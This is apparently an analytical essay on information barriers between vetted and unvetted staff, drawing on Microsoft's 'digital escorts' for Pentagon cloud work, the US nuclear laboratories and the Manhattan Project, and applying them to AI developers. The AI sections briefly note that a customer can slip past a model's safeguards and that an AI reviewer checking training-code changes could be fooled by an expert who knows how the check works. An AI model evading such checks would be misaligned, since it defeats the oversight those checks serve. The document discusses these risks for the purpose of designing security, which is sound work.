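Large cloud companies often use a "follow-the-sun" schedule, in which the engineers on duty are wherever it is daytime. Suppose a storage service in a US government region starts to fail at 3 a.m. Virginia time, when it is 8 a.m. in Dublin and early afternoon in Hyderabad.

1. **Alarm.** Monitoring software alerts the engineer on duty. In an ordinary region this could be someone in Hyderabad. In the government region it must be a screened engineer in the United States, who is either on a night shift or asleep.
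2. **Access.** The engineer requests temporary access to the affected machines and a manager approves it. At Microsoft, this access covers one incident for a limited time, and the engineer needs a smart card and a locked-down computer.
3. **First response.** The engineer follows written instructions, restarts the service and moves traffic to healthy machines. Many incidents end here.
4. **Diagnosis.** This time the restart fails. The error comes from code that a team in Dublin rewrote last month. The team is at work but cannot log in. The engineer in Virginia can send them the error logs, but only after checking that the logs contain no government data.
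5. **Repair.** Someone in Dublin writes a fix and tests it in an ordinary region, which may run a newer version of the software. The engineer in Virginia has to decide whether to install it.
6. **Closing.** The company withdraws the engineer's access and keeps a record of what happened.

A screened engineer with good instructions can handle the alarm and the first response, but diagnosis and repair depend on someone who knows the code. If nobody in the United States knows it well enough, the company can wait, install a fix that the screened engineer doesn't understand, or give the Dublin team access.

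Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and sick leave. If a government region ran 30 services and each needed its own specialist on duty, the company would need about 150 screened specialists, however few customers the region had. In practice, a company would put specialists on call at home and have each cover several services. This is cheaper, but the person who answers an alarm will more often be working on unfamiliar code.

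### The running costs

New features can reach government customers late. In the second half of October 2026, AWS added Lambda durable functions, which let a program pause and later resume, to GovCloud (AWS, 2026). Government customers got them about ten months after ordinary AWS customers, who had been able to use them since the previous December. Other features on AWS's lists seem to have arrived in GovCloud at the same time as elsewhere. Security approvals and separate hardware also cause some of the delay, so staffing doesn't explain all of it.

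AWS has also typically charged about a fifth more for common server types in GovCloud than in its ordinary Virginia region. That premium also covers separate data centres and audits, and outsiders can't tell how much of it pays for screened staff.

The smaller support teams are harder to measure because the companies don't publish their size. AWS offers a 15-minute response to customers on its most expensive support plan, and a small night shift can probably manage that. But a response only means someone has started on the problem, and it may still take hours to reach an engineer who can solve it.

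The best evidence that these costs matter is what Microsoft did to avoid them.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade been using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held unclassified but highly sensitive information, including material that directly supported military operations. Foreign persons were not allowed access to them. Microsoft got round the rule with "digital escorts", cleared Americans who typed in commands for the engineers in China.

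When a Microsoft product needed maintenance, an engineer in China opened a ticket and an escort in the United States picked it up. They met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system.

#### Why Microsoft did it

Indy Crowley, a former Microsoft programme manager, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. Microsoft considered this too expensive to do widely, since many of its engineers were in India, China and the European Union. Crowley described the escorts as "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed using escorts because it was too risky, and that Crowley and a senior executive had dismissed the concern. Crowley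 did not recall the discussion.

The arrangement started around 2016. That July, Microsoft (2016) told customers that it verified the US citizenship of Azure Government's operators. This could have been literally true if "operators" meant only the people at the keyboard.

#### What the escorts could and could not do

Microsoft hired escorts through contractors. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job in January 2025 starting at $18 an hour. Applicants had to hold a Secret clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military, so they already had clearances. An Insight Global escort told ProPublica that the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China, and that the escorts could not tell whether the engineers' commands were safe.

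Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would "have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He said escorts were there mainly to stop engineers from viewing passwords and customer data. They also provided "a recording and a witness" and could end a session that looked suspicious. He thought only the people who worked on a cloud service knew enough to fix its underlying problems.

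The escorts kept foreign engineers from browsing freely through military files, and the logs would have helped investigators after an attack. Microsoft also had automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said these controls left minimal risk. But the escorts offered very little protection against a skilled engineer trying to slip in a harmful command. Government guidelines for maintenance by uncleared workers had long called for escorts who were both cleared and technically qualified, but Microsoft's contractors recruited mostly for the clearance.

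There is no public evidence that an escorted engineer ever attacked the government's systems. The Pentagon opened an investigation but later told ProPublica it could not comment on whether it had found anything.

#### How much the government knew

Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica obtained a copy of the security plan that Microsoft gave the Pentagon, which described "escorted access" but didn't mention China or foreign engineers. When ProPublica first asked DISA about digital escorts, a spokesperson contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who had heard of them. A former Insight Global contractor had complained to the Defense Department in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed the contractor and three others, then closed the case and referred it to management.

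### What changed after July 2025

The Pentagon and Congress responded quickly:

- **18 July 2025.** Three days after the story appeared, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems (ProPublica).
- **Later in July.** ProPublica reported the same practice in Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used. Microsoft had earlier told customers that screened US persons supported that cloud.
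- **August.** Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" (ProPublica). He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme, including the code that Chinese nationals had submitted, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.
- **September.** The Pentagon barred staff in China from working on its cloud systems. Engineers from "non-adversarial countries" could still work under escort, but the escort now had to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Logs had to identify both people, their countries of origin and the commands they ran (ProPublica).
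- **December.** President Trump signed a law that requires the defense secretary to ban direct or indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also required the Pentagon to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years (ProPublica).

The September rules still let an engineer in India or Ireland direct an escort, so Hegseth did not get the complete ban he had called for. But the rules remove much of the saving from this arrangement, because an escort who can judge whether a change to a storage system is safe won't work for $18 an hour and could often have made the change themselves.

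Summaries of the December law differ on whom it covers. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries, even under a US citizen's supervision. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people located in those countries. A citizenship test would exclude a Chinese green-card holder in Seattle, who is a US person, while a location test would allow the green-card holder but exclude an American engineer working from Shanghai. A cautious company would probably exclude both.

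### Running AI systems behind a barrier

The Pentagon wanted foreign engineers kept away from its systems, but Microsoft needed those engineers to repair them. Using escorts let Microsoft formally comply with the rule while the engineers still decided what was done inside the systems. Any company that gives one group the access and leaves the expertise with another will be tempted to do something similar, particularly during an outage. The barrier then does little to stop anyone who can write a command that the escort doesn't understand.

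An AI developer could run into this problem with some tasks and not others.

| Task | A vetted team can probably do alone | Needs people who built the system |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model on a classified network | Installing it, watching for failures, replacing machines | Explaining and correcting strange behaviour by the model |
| Repairing a failed training run | Replacing broken chips and restarting from the last saved copy | Finding out why the model has stopped learning properly |
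| Investigating misuse | Reading flagged conversations and suspending accounts | Finding and closing the gap in the safeguards |

#### Serving a model on a classified network

Cleared engineers load the finished model onto the chips, connect it to the agency's software and install new versions. They need to understand the software that runs the model, but not how researchers trained it. Keeping one person on the machines and another on the model software day and night takes about ten cleared people, across the developer and its cloud provider, for each separately staffed network.

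The cloud provider could supply many of these people. According to Info-Tech Research Group, AWS has put $1 billion into a programme that places its engineers in customers' teams to build AI systems. Engineers with clearances could do much of the installation on a classified network, but they would know little about how the model was made.

That matters when the fault is in the model rather than the machines. Suppose that after an update a model starts leaving dates out of its summaries of intelligence reports. The cleared team can write some fictional reports and check whether the model leaves dates out of those summaries too. If it does, they can send the fictional reports to the developer's ordinary research staff, who can fix the problem without a clearance. If the fault appears only with real reports, someone who understands the model needs access to those reports to investigate. This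 is a good reason to have a few cleared researchers as well as cleared engineers, as OpenAI promised the Pentagon it would.

Cleared researchers will also have testing to do. The December 2025 law requires standards for testing publicly available AI models that intelligence agencies use in classified environments, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. An engineer can run such a test from instructions, but explaining a poor result may require a researcher.

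#### Repairing a failed training run

Chips fail often during a large training run. The engineers on duty can replace them and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model, much as they would restart a storage service.

It is much harder to know what to do when every chip works but the model's error rate suddenly jumps. The cause might be a bad batch of data, a rounding problem or a flaw in a new training method. The people who chose the data and wrote the method are the most likely to recognise it. If the run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, waiting ten hours for a suitable US person to wake up costs $1 million. A manager under that pressure could easily decide to let an excluded researcher dictate changes to someone who has access.

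This would be riskier than dictating a firewall update. A bad firewall rule may show up quickly in a security scan, but a harmful change to training code might only make the model slightly worse, or make it misbehave in rare situations that nobody tests. The go-between could ask an AI model to check the change. That would probably catch a crude attack, but it would be less reliable against an expert who knew how the check worked.

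#### Investigating misuse

Suppose an automated filter flags a customer who seems to be asking for help breaking into a hospital's network. A screened analyst who knows about cyberattacks can read the conversation, look for linked accounts and suspend them without knowing how the model works.

If the customer got past the safeguards with a new trick, the analyst can record the trick, but the people who trained the filter have to retrain it to detect similar ones. On a classified network, the conversation may be secret, so the agency would have to either let a cleared specialist read it or produce an unclassified description detailed enough for the uncleared team to use.

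#### How often the vetted team would get stuck

Whether screened staff can run the systems alone depends on how many people understand each part. In a hypothetical training system with 30 parts, four people know each part well enough to repair it. If half of the developer's technical staff are US persons, spread across the parts at random, the chance that a given part has no US person among its four is one in 16. About two of the 30 parts would then have nobody allowed to repair them. If the rule requires a clearance and only a fifth of the staff hold one, that number rises to about 12.

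In real teams, the gaps would probably cluster in a few specialities, because people often recruit former classmates and colleagues. A developer with two gaps could train a US person to cover each, but one with 12 would have to retrain or clear a large part of its staff before the rule took effect, or it would soon need escorts.

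## Can open and classified research share a site? The US national laboratories

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. It runs one itself, and outside organisations such as universities and companies run the other 16 under contract. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain America's nuclear weapons. They also employ foreign scientists and publish a great deal of ordinary research. An AI developer with a cleared group would also be trying to combine classified and open work, so the laboratories are a better comparison than an aircraft factory or a cloud support team.

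Most of the weapons laboratories' work is unclassified. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) put the share at perhaps 70% to 75%. In 1998 the three laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and longer-term researchers, including 1,824 from countries the Department of Energy considers sensitive. The laboratories had good reason to invite them, since the department's laboratories do only 1% to 2% of the world's research and development.

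### Zones, badges and networks

Each weapons laboratory divides its site into zones. The table simplifies the department's scheme.

| Zone | What is there | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Public area | Museums, visitor centres | Anyone |
| Property protection area | Unclassified offices and laboratories | Staff and approved visitors with a badge, including foreign nationals |
| Limited area | Classified documents and computers | Staff with an L or Q clearance, and others under escort |
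| Protected and material access areas | Plutonium and other weapons-usable material, as at Los Alamos | Normally Q-cleared staff whose job requires it |

Badges show what clearance, if any, a person has, so a scientist can check before starting a sensitive conversation. If an uncleared person has to enter a limited area, for example to repair a pump, a cleared escort stays with them and colleagues put away anything classified. Classified computers are on a separate network.

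Staff cleared to enter a secure area may still be barred from parts of it. At Los Alamos, only some staff in X Division, which designs weapons, could use the locked vault where two hard drives with nuclear weapons data belonged. The drives went missing in 2000 and turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the division's security perimeter.

The two clearances also divide cleared staff. A Q clearance can cover secret weapons design data, but an L clearance cannot. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), a review of the hard drive incident, quotes an X Division employee who wanted L clearances abolished there to avoid working in a building "where we can't speak freely". An AI developer that put two levels of vetted staff in one office could expect the same complaint.

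Before scientists publish, trained reviewers check their papers for classified or controlled information. Los Alamos has marked even its senior scientists' complaint about security restrictions as approved for public release. That complaint, *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999), says that 459 foreign nationals then held technical positions there, all in unclassified work.

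### Working in the open area while waiting

According to Wilhelmy, many weapons scientists joined Los Alamos for its non-weapons research, and some later found equally interesting problems on the classified side.

Suppose a US citizen with a new doctorate in materials science takes a job at Livermore that requires a Q clearance. The clearance probably takes about eight months, as a contractor's Top Secret clearance does. In the meantime, the researcher works in an office outside the limited area, simulating how ordinary metals deform under pressure. They can publish the results and discuss methods with cleared colleagues, who must not discuss any weapon the methods might apply to. Once cleared, the researcher moves to the classified network and applies the same methods to plutonium.

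The wait does little harm here because the unclassified job is useful and prepares the researcher for the classified one. A foreign postdoctoral researcher could also take the unclassified job, but would have to become a citizen before taking the classified one. Some do, and one naturalised citizen, the plutonium expert Siegfried Hecker, became director of Los Alamos.

An AI developer could copy this arrangement for dangerous-capability testing. A new tester could begin with public biology questions and move to classified ones later.

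### Berkeley without secrets, and Livermore's open campus

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory allows no classified information on its site, so it does not have to divide the site into open and classified zones. A limited number of staff still hold clearances because they take part in classified work or discussions elsewhere. The deputy director approves each clearance request, and the laboratory may suspend a clearance if the holder will not need classified access for 90 days or more.

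A small AI developer could do the same if it had a few experts who advised the government. They could read classified threat reports at an agency's offices, so the company would not need its own SCIF. But they could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had read, so the company would benefit only from advice they could give without revealing it.

The neighbouring Livermore and Sandia California laboratories tried something between Berkeley's approach and their own. In 2011 they opened the Livermore Valley Open Campus, a shared area for unclassified research. It covers 110 acres and includes an advanced manufacturing laboratory (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Livermore Valley Open Campus (LVOC)*, the campus lies along the boundaries of the two laboratories, and outside researchers can stay for anything from a few hours to months,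 working beside laboratory staff on subjects such as bioscience, cyber security and hydrogen.

Pleasanton Weekly cites growing security requirements and a changing workforce as the laboratories' reasons for building the open site. The old process for giving outsiders access was also slow. *National Laboratories Welcome Business Partnerships*, from the Hacienda business park's newsletter, calls it "formidable and time-consuming". Sandia already knew that an open site could work, because its Combustion Research Facility had welcomed outside scientists for 30 years.

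The laboratories created the campus by moving the fence rather than adding gates to it. A university chemist can now reach a shared laboratory without passing weapons offices, and weapons scientists can walk over to meet the chemist. Those scientists still know classified information, so the laboratories rely on them to know what they may say. Most accounts of the campus come from the laboratories or from local businesses that benefit from it, and they describe easier access rather than better research.

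### After Wen Ho Lee

In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born US citizen who worked on weapons codes, amid suspicions that China had obtained American warhead designs. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but not with passing them to China. In September 2000, after nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count.

Lee was a cleared citizen, but many of the new restrictions fell on foreign scientists who had no access to secrets. Politicians proposed ending all foreign visits. The Energy Department instead tightened its rules on visitors and on what staff could tell foreigners about unclassified technology. Wilhelmy reports that managers at Los Alamos shut some foreign nationals out of their offices, refused to renew some postdoctoral posts and stopped foreign staff from applying for jobs they were qualified for.

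Recruitment suffered within months. In February 1999, as the controversy grew, Los Alamos chose five people, all foreign nationals, for its most sought-after fellowships. Three of them, from Russia, China and India, turned the laboratory down, and the top two told their sponsors that the situation at Los Alamos was the reason. Some of the best mentors stopped recruiting foreign postdoctoral researchers because nobody could promise those researchers a future there.

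Three refusals are a small sample, and the senior scientists who reported them were arguing against the restrictions. Their figures on applicants are more useful. Of the 340 people who applied for postdoctoral posts between December 1997 and February 1999, 53% were foreign nationals, and 41% of the foreign nationals came from sensitive countries. A ban on applicants from those countries would have excluded about 22% of all applicants. An advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher in nuclear materials drew 24 applicants, none of whom was a US citizen.

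The National Academies committee knew of no study that had traced the loss of classified information to scientific exchange with foreigners. It had not seen the classified assessments, so it could not rule out such losses. It also warned that most first-rate researchers find a life "behind the fence" unattractive, and said that the laboratories recruited for weapons work by offering open research alongside it.

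The missing hard drives made matters worse in 2000. FBI agents questioned staff at work, and some employees took out second mortgages to pay lawyers. Baker and Hamilton concluded that the Lee case, the hard drive investigation and a recent fire at Los Alamos had together devastated morale and productivity. One employee told them that the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. Programmers also had many other job offers in those years because of the dot-com boom.

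Some of the new rules were impractical. Baker and Hamilton found employees who could not run programs they needed because these took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Presumably nobody could leave a classified computer running unattended. Training a large AI model takes weeks, so a similar rule would make it impossible.

### The polygraph and 10 spies

The Energy Department also began requiring polygraph tests for staff in key positions. The tests record breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Scientists at Los Alamos objected strongly, partly because they doubted that the tests worked.

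The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) supported many of their doubts. Police investigating a theft can ask about that theft, but an examiner screening employees has no specific event to ask about and must use general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. An honest scientist who once said slightly too much at a conference may not know whether the truthful answer is yes.

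The council then worked out what would happen if a laboratory system tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. The examiner must also choose how suspicious a result has to be for the person to fail.

| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
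|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| To protect the innocent | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. If the laboratories dismissed them all, they would lose 16% of their innocent staff. With the second, only 41 people fail, but eight of the 10 spies pass, so they keep their access and have a test result in their favour. A more accurate test would help, but innocent people outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a test with a low rate of false alarms would flag far more innocent people than spies.

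In actual use, the polygraph could well be less accurate than 0.90. The polygraph studies that the National Research Council reviewed covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. Few of these people had as much to lose as a spy, or as much reason to practise beating the test.

A supporter of screening can reply that a failed test need only start an inquiry. If each inquiry took an investigator two days, the first setting would create 3,212 days of work, or nearly 15 years for one person. Fifteen investigators could finish in a year, and the government might think that worthwhile if the inquiries found the eight spies. The test may also deter some spies or prompt confessions, and the table doesn't include either effect.

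The same arithmetic applies to any search for a few spies among many honest employees. If a developer with 2,000 staff, two of them spies, used a test like the first one, it would put about 320 innocent people under suspicion. Software that flags unusual downloads would have the same problem, though a company can check a download log without accusing anybody.

### The Hamre Commission

In October 2000 the energy secretary asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a Commission on Science and Security covering all the energy department's laboratories. In its May 2002 report, the commission found that the department was putting both its secrets and its science at risk, largely because scientists and security staff no longer trusted each other.

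Hamre explained the main recommendation in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology). The department had a few small "islands" of very sensitive work in an "ocean" of unclassified science. If it tried to guard everything, it would protect the sensitive work badly. After the Lee case, it had applied many of the new measures everywhere, including at laboratories that did no classified work.

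Hamre was especially critical of "sensitive unclassified information", a category that nobody could define. The category confused scientists and security staff, and laboratories invented their own labels for it. The commission wanted the department to drop it and either classify information properly or control it under a law with clear definitions. Hamre also criticized the deemed-export rules, which were so vague that laboratory staff cut back their work with foreign scientists for fear of breaking them.

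The Commission on Science and Security also made recommendations about who should be in charge:

- The laboratory's director should be both its chief scientist and its chief security officer, and answer for failures in either role.
- The director, not a separate security office, should control the security budget.
- Scientists should help to write the rules that they will have to follow.
- The department should use polygraphs mainly in investigations, and only sparingly to screen staff.

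The Energy Department said it had started on 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics. But about a decade later, another National Research Council committee found that staff still felt micromanaged by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories for the department. Lab Manager reports that the committee thought security had improved enough to need no special attention, but that the two sides still had to rebuild trust. A company that mishandled the first year of a split might also face resentment long after it had fixed the rules.

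### Chinese scientists at the laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Congress has since imposed a version of the ban that the department resisted in 1999. Since 15 April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver to enter the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* requires the energy secretary to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before the visit, that admitting the person serves national security and that they will see nothing classified. Citizens of other countries on the department's sensitive list need a background review, which Congress thinks should take no more than 15 days.

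The ban does not apply to permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can still work in the unclassified part of Los Alamos, while one on a work visa needs a waiver. ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024) reported that the Biden administration had objected to the proposal in June 2024 because the laboratories already screened visitors.

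Congress also exempted any part of a site that does not directly support NNSA's work. Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, notes that the laboratories may partition shared buildings for this purpose, and gives the example of Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser used for both weapons research and basic science. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the Livermore Valley Open Campus. The campus does no classified work, but NNSA helped found it and its stated purpose includes national security, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping Chinese visitors out of its laboratories too.

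A bill in Congress, the GATE Act, would go further by adding Cuba to the list and extending the ban to all 17 laboratories, with waivers, according to *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026). Berkeley would then have to turn away Chinese scientists although it has no secrets on site. The bill's Senate sponsors introduced it in March 2025 and complained in June 2026 that Democrats had blocked it in committee, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

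A ban on that scale would affect thousands of people. According to Energy Department figures that two senators cite in a letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the whole laboratory system in fiscal year 2025, held 1,300 long research assignments and accounted for 2,100 employees. The senators do not say how many had green cards or worked at the weapons laboratories. The Washington Free Beacon repeats a much larger figure of 28,028 Chinese visitors between September 2021 and August 2024, but it also describes these as trips, so the figure may count one person several times.

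Supporters of a ban worry about the knowledge scientists take home as well as about spying. *The Los Alamos Club*, from the National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group, counts at least 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to support research there. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and at least one had held a Q clearance. That is fewer than five people a year, and returning home is not theft, but a laboratory that trains people in its open area loses control of what they learned there. An AI developer would mind this more, because its former staff could join a direct competitor.

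The White House has not settled on one position on global talent. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that the White House promised in an August strategy to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in scientific fields important to national security. In its National Security Strategy the previous year, the administration had said that global talent undercuts American workers.

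### The laboratories' work with AI developers

Protecting American AI has become one of the arguments for restricting foreign scientists. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is building a shared AI and supercomputing platform for research (MeriTalk). Two months later, eleven Republican senators cited the risk to American AI when they asked the department to act against Chinese nationals at the laboratories (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026).

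The laboratories also use commercial models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. The laboratories supplied the secure building and most of the cleared users, and OpenAI supplied a finished model without needing to clear the researchers who had trained it.

In Anthropic's work with NNSA, information moved the other way, from the classified side to the open one. NNSA's experts tested whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They could not share their classified knowledge with Anthropic, so they wrote a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers were allowed to read. In 2025 Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's homework. The laboratories usually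 share classified knowledge this way: someone who has it writes a version that others may use. This works if a useful version can be written, and it takes time from the few people able to write one.

### What a company could copy

An AI developer could copy the small islands, the open area where new staff start work, and the use of a single manager for both research and security. It could also avoid the "sensitive" category that Hamre disliked. If a company applies that label to all its unpublished work, its researchers will either ignore the label or stop talking to each other.

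The National Academies thought that companies already combined open and secret work. Computer chip makers joined open research on materials but kept their designs and manufacturing methods secret. The committee believed that nuclear secrets were equally separate from the science that needed openness, because spies mostly wanted detailed designs and the know-how to build them. But at an AI developer, the know-how for training a model is a large part of the research. If three-quarters of a weapons laboratory's work is unclassified, its scientists can have a full career in unclassified work. A developer that restricted its training methods to cleared staff might leave too little other work to occupy a good researcher without a clearance.

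The laboratories' open areas can also be truly open because the government pays for them. Wilhelmy argued that Los Alamos could tolerate losing some unclassified technology because, unlike a company, it did not depend on that technology for profit or survival. A developer's "open" area would still contain trade secrets, so it would need company access lists even where nobody needed a clearance.

Weapons scientists also tend to stay for a long time, and few other employers want their skills. An eight-month wait is about 2% of a 30-year career but 22% of a three-year stay at an AI developer. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, so a laboratory can build a vault around it and train people in what they may say, whereas a valuable AI training method may appear in a Chinese competitor's paper within months. A developer would therefore need someone to review its restrictions every few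 months and remove the ones that no longer protected anything.

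## Do information barriers slow or weaken research?

Even if nobody resigns, a barrier between cleared and uncleared staff could slow a developer's research. An uncleared team may spend a month on an experiment that a cleared team has already abandoned. A mistake in restricted code may survive longer because fewer people read it. Two people on opposite sides of the barrier may each have half of a solution and never find out. Managers who can see only one of two projects, like the Pentagon cost analysts who had no access to the A-12, cannot tell which deserves more staff or computing time.

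A barrier can also help research. Members of a small closed group have fewer meetings and fewer outsiders asking for changes, as at Skunk Works. They may talk more frankly about failed experiments if they trust that nothing they say will reach a competitor.

The damage depends partly on how the barrier divides the staff. A research staff of 200 contains 19,900 possible pairs of colleagues. If 50 of the 200 are cleared, the barrier separates 7,500 of those pairs, or 38%. The real loss is smaller because most pairs would never have discussed their work and cleared researchers can still listen to uncleared ones, but a manager cannot know in advance which conversations would have mattered.

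### The Manhattan Project's compartments

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is probably the fullest historical test of frontier research behind information barriers. Its compartments predate General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project and is famous for them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government research committee required strict compartments and employee clearances for uranium work in 1940, about two years before the army took over.

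Groves applied the rule to a project that grew to tens of thousands of people. Workers learned only what they needed for their jobs and could discuss the work only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Only he knew about the entire project, so he could compare all its parts.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was an exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held weekly colloquia where scientists from every discipline worked on hard problems together. Scientists inside the laboratory could talk to each other fairly freely, though it was closed to outsiders.

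In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalled that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, tested ideas on him when he was a junior member of staff because Feynman would tell him when he was wrong. Niels Bohr, already world-famous, sought him out for the same reason. Feynman also described crossing between compartments before Los Alamos was ready, when his group at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn what each team there was working on. By his account, one team had spent three months on a problem and solved it in half an hour after he suggested a different approach.

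Feynman told these recollections decades later, shaped them to entertain an audience, and admitted to having a very bad memory. They illustrate how candour and outside ideas can help, but they aren't evidence of how often this happened.

Openness within Los Alamos created a security risk. The physicist Klaus Fuchs used his car to carry secrets out of the laboratory for the Soviet Union, and tighter compartments might have limited what he could pass on. Secrecy did not stop careless talk, however. The Manhattan Project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks that investigators traced came from carelessness or ignorance, the National Counterintelligence Center reports.

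Groves also set security concerns aside when he thought the work required it. In the summer of 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". A research director at an AI developer could not order a clearance, because the government would decide.

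The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945, about three years after the army took over, so very fast work is possible with compartments. We can't know whether the project would have been faster without them. It also had enough money to pursue several ways of separating uranium at once, so it could tolerate more duplicated effort than most companies can.

### The computing staff who learned what the numbers meant

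Feynman's best-known example is the staff who ran the laboratory's IBM punch-card machines, which calculated how the bomb would behave. The army had picked many of them for their engineering ability but told them nothing about the purpose of the work. By his account, they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain what the calculations were for. The staff began working nights without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in three months.

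Archer's *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (2021) partly supports this. It reports that output rose from less than one problem a month to 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. Both accounts put the later rate at three problems a month, but they differ on the earlier rate, so the work became nine times as fast by Feynman's account and more than three times as fast by Archer's.

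The explanation may have had less effect than Feynman thought. Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, with differently coloured cards, on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. The laboratory had also started using more capable multiplying machines in November 1944, and Feynman had replaced a supervisor who, he said, was too absorbed in playing with the machines to supervise anyone.

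The timing nonetheless supports Feynman's account. He took over in January 1945, yet the group completed no problems in March. Archer thinks Feynman explained the work to the staff in April, when output jumped. However, Archer relies on Feynman for the story about motivation, so this does not independently confirm the cause. The explanation may also have led the staff to the faster methods by helping them understand the calculation.

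An AI developer could easily repeat the army's mistake. Suppose uncleared engineers maintain the computing cluster for a restricted training run and know only that certain jobs must finish. They can't tell which errors matter, suggest a more efficient way to get the same result, or notice that a job is pointless.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

The most serious failure Feynman described was at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form. Staff there kept getting their measurements of the uranium wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit, but the army at first refused because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

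When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle the purified, explosive form the same way. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded the plant would never hold that much in one place. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that sustain a nuclear reaction, and so makes them far more effective. A small fraction of the bomb quantity, dissolved in water, could start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

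Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could be stored safely, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, since workers had stacked boxes on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules reliably without understanding them, and the colonel agreed. The engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

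This too is Feynman's recollection, and he may have exaggerated when he said the plant would otherwise have blown up. But it is easy to believe that the danger arose because the people who understood the physics could not see the plant, so no one there knew the physics.

### Patents that the government kept secret

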